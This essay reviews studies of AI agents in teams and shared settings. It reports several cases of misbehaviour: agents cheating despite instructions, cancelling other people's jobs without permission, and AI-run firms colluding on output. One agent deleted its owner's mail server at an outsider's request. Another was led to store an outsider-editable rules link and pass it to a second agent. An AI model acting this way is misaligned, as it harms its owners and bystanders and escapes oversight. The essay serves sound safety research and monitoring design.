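Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A model that works safely in a team on one task may therefore not do so on another.

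The main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. Agents in teams kept to their assigned parts. They were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to repair it once they knew. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the models, and it fell to 4 once the analysis accounted for testing, discovery and repair. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers did not control those behaviours directly and relied on an AI model to label them. On the news task, the pattern consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

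A group chat helped only some models on the sepsis task, and peer review did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The best results came when the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work and one programmer served as safety lead, with authority to change any file. Either measure alone helped unevenly. The specification made agents more cautious in their own parts but did not get them to test the whole system, which the safety lead did.

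All the models came from Anthropic, and "safe" here meant close to what a single agent would have chosen. A safety lead still helps human oversight, because a person who cannot read nine logs can start with the lead's. But the lead is software, so the person who set up the team is still responsible if it fails. A forum has no shared project and no manager to appoint a lead. Its operator could assign one agent to look for harm to outsiders and let it hold posts, but that agent would be another AI moderator and would need the same independent checks.

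### One agent for each person

Teams like these share a goal, but agents on a forum work for different owners. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and compete for the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for approving code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. In each, they compared a coordinator (one agent serving everybody) with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could send messages.

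The coordinator did better than the team in all four settings, though not for every model and condition. With Claude Opus 5 managing the computing budget, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result and the team 30 per cent. Larger teams often did less, and with Claude Sonnet 5 the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Agents built on some other models cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without permission several times per run.

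The group orders show why reading one agent's log may not reveal the problem. One user would ask for something specific, such as only a side dish. That user's agent sent the request to the agent placing the order, the buyer, in at least 94 per cent of completed runs, but the buyer had it in view when ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. The sender's log shows a message properly sent, and the buyer's log shows an order that fits everything the buyer had read. A person would have to compare the two logs and their timing to see what went wrong.

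The remedy that worked best varied by task. Adding an agent as team lead improved results for the computing budget. For group orders, letting only a lead place the order barely helped. With this change, 47 per cent of reruns of failed Opus 5 orders succeeded, compared with 46 per cent of plain reruns. Blocking any order until the buyer had read all its messages raised this to 73 per cent. This preset limit worked without anyone having to judge the order. At the clinic, clearer instructions about urgent patients alone raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent with a coordinator.

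The coordinator has an advantage in this comparison because it receives every request in one place. The researchers also designed the scenarios so that people's requests would conflict, so the gaps don't apply to tasks where agents rarely interfere with each other. A single coordinator is also hardly practical for a forum whose agents have thousands of owners. It would have to decide whose wishes came first, which is a matter of governance, and the owners would want a way to challenge its decisions.

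### Written rules and automatic fines

The simplest way to govern a group of agents is to tell them the rules. Vaid's agents were all told not to cheat, and many cheated anyway. Competition can also weaken instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. The models were instructed to stay truthful. A model wrote two versions of each message, 20 simulated readers voted, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning version.

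For Qwen, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, which is the 188.6 per cent increase in the paper's abstract. For Llama, it fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent. The experiments covered five kinds of harmful content for each of the two models, and training increased the harm in nine of these ten cases. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and education instead of by biography, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. Competing for an audience can therefore make a model less truthful, but how much depends on the model, the task and the audience.

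One trained model reported that a bombing had killed 80 people, when the news article gave the toll as at least 78. An inspector would probably let that through. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in such errors from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, the inspector would have to check about 500 posts from before the change and 500 from after. At 30 seconds each, that takes more than eight hours, and longer if each claim needs looking up. An owner who keeps rewriting an agent's instructions to win more votes on a forum applies similar pressure without retraining the model.

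*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared written rules with automatic enforcement. Two AI-run firms sold the same two products and chose how much of each to produce. Prices fell as total output rose. The firms could not communicate, but each could profit by concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival. Like the trading programs that learned to restrain their orders, the firms often did this without being told to cooperate.

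The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three arrangements. The first had no rules, and the second added a written ban on collusion to the firms' instructions. In the third, a conventional program monitored the public sales figures and penalised signs of collusion. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of a round's profit, and could include suspension from the market.

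| Arrangement | Runs with severe collusion | Runs with strong or severe collusion | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 76,711 |
| Automatic enforcement | 5.6% | 24.4% | 66,815 |

The written ban prevented at most five severe cases in 90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Firms built on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models.

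Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this with a condition for deterrence:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*.

Here Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding in a round, *p* is the probability that the program detects it and acts, and *S* is the expected penalty. If collusion earns an extra $100 and the program catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty must average at least $400. If a written ban carries no penalty, *S* is zero, so the ban works only on agents that obey without an incentive.

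The result is less conclusive than the table suggests. The enforcement program and the researchers both used concentrated sales as the sign of collusion, so firms that learned to stay just under the program's threshold would look innocent by both measures. Lower profits are more independent evidence, but the fines account for part of the fall. Under enforcement, the firms also received a notice in every round, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the fines. The experiment had only two firms, which are much easier to watch than thousands of agents.

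Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that the same structure could help to moderate forums. Like trading halts, it would work better for limits on posting rates than for false accusations. Fines changed what the simulated firms did next because the firms had instructions to maximise profit, but an agent on a forum may have nothing to lose. The operator could suspend the agent or charge its owner, but both depend on knowing who the owner is. Automatic enforcement does help accountability, because the program could apply only penalties that people had published beforehand and it logged each one, so an auditor could check whether it had followed the rules.

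### Blame along a chain of agents

Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent obeys the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with AI agents that had email accounts and could run commands. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server, without the owner's knowledge or agreement, because someone else had asked it to keep a secret.

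Shapira and colleagues list five candidates for blame but don't choose between them: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the developers who allowed the agent software to run any command, and the company that trained the model. Each of these except the agent could have prevented the damage at a different point. In this case the owner was also the victim, so terms that make the owner solely responsible would place all the blame on the person harmed.

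A chain of agents makes this worse. In another case, an outsider persuaded an agent to store a link to rules that the outsider could edit. The agent then shared the link with a second agent without being asked. If the second agent had caused harm, its owner would never have dealt with the outsider and might not have known the link existed. These are individual cases from a deliberate attempt to make agents fail, so they are not evidence of how often such failures happen. But they show that an investigator needs a record of who gave each instruction and how it reached the agent, as well as what the agent did.

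### What to measure in a group

The most direct test is to run the same task with one agent and with many, and compare the results. An agent's solo score can't replace this comparison, since the gap between Mythos Preview's solo and group scores ranged from 3 to 59 points across tasks. A forum's operator usually cannot copy its members' agents, but could ask some owners to volunteer theirs for a closed trial before opening the site more widely.

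On the live site, the operator should measure how bad behaviour spreads by recording which agents read a bad post before its removal. It can then compare how often those agents later do something similar with how often other agents do. If 50 agents read each bad post and 4 per cent copy it, each post leads to two more and the problem grows. If 1 per cent copy it, each post leads to half a post on average and the problem dies out. Halving the number of readers has the same effect as halving the rate of copying, so the operator can try to reduce either. The comparison can mislead because agents that read the same post may also have similar instructions, so the operator should compare agents that are otherwise alike.

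The operator also needs to know whether any agents take responsibility for problems that affect the whole site. It could plant an obvious but harmless fault, such as a post recommending a fake download that does nothing, and count how many agents notice it, report it or pass it on. If hundreds read the post and none report it, each agent is probably leaving that to the others. The operator should also measure some outcomes across the whole site, such as the share of posts that expose private information, because a small rise in each agent's error rate can't be seen in any single agent's log.

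Simulation results can't be used as estimates for a real site. Most of these experiments deliberately created conflict through a faulty test, two incompatible goals or a budget too small for everyone, so they show what agents do under pressure but not how often that pressure arises. They mostly used identical copies of one model, while a forum mixes many models and instructions. They also left out interventions by the agents' owners and lawsuits. In several experiments, AI models played the audience or judged the results, and these models may share blind spots with the agents they judged. Realistic simulations also take a lot of computing. Running 74 of the scenarios that Paliskara and colleagues built once each, with Opus 5 teams, processes about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

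Observational studies of Moltbook cover real agents with real owners, but the public posts do not show what an agent had read before writing, except when it was replying. The operator's servers handle every request for a post, so the operator could record which posts each agent requested and let outside researchers study those records.
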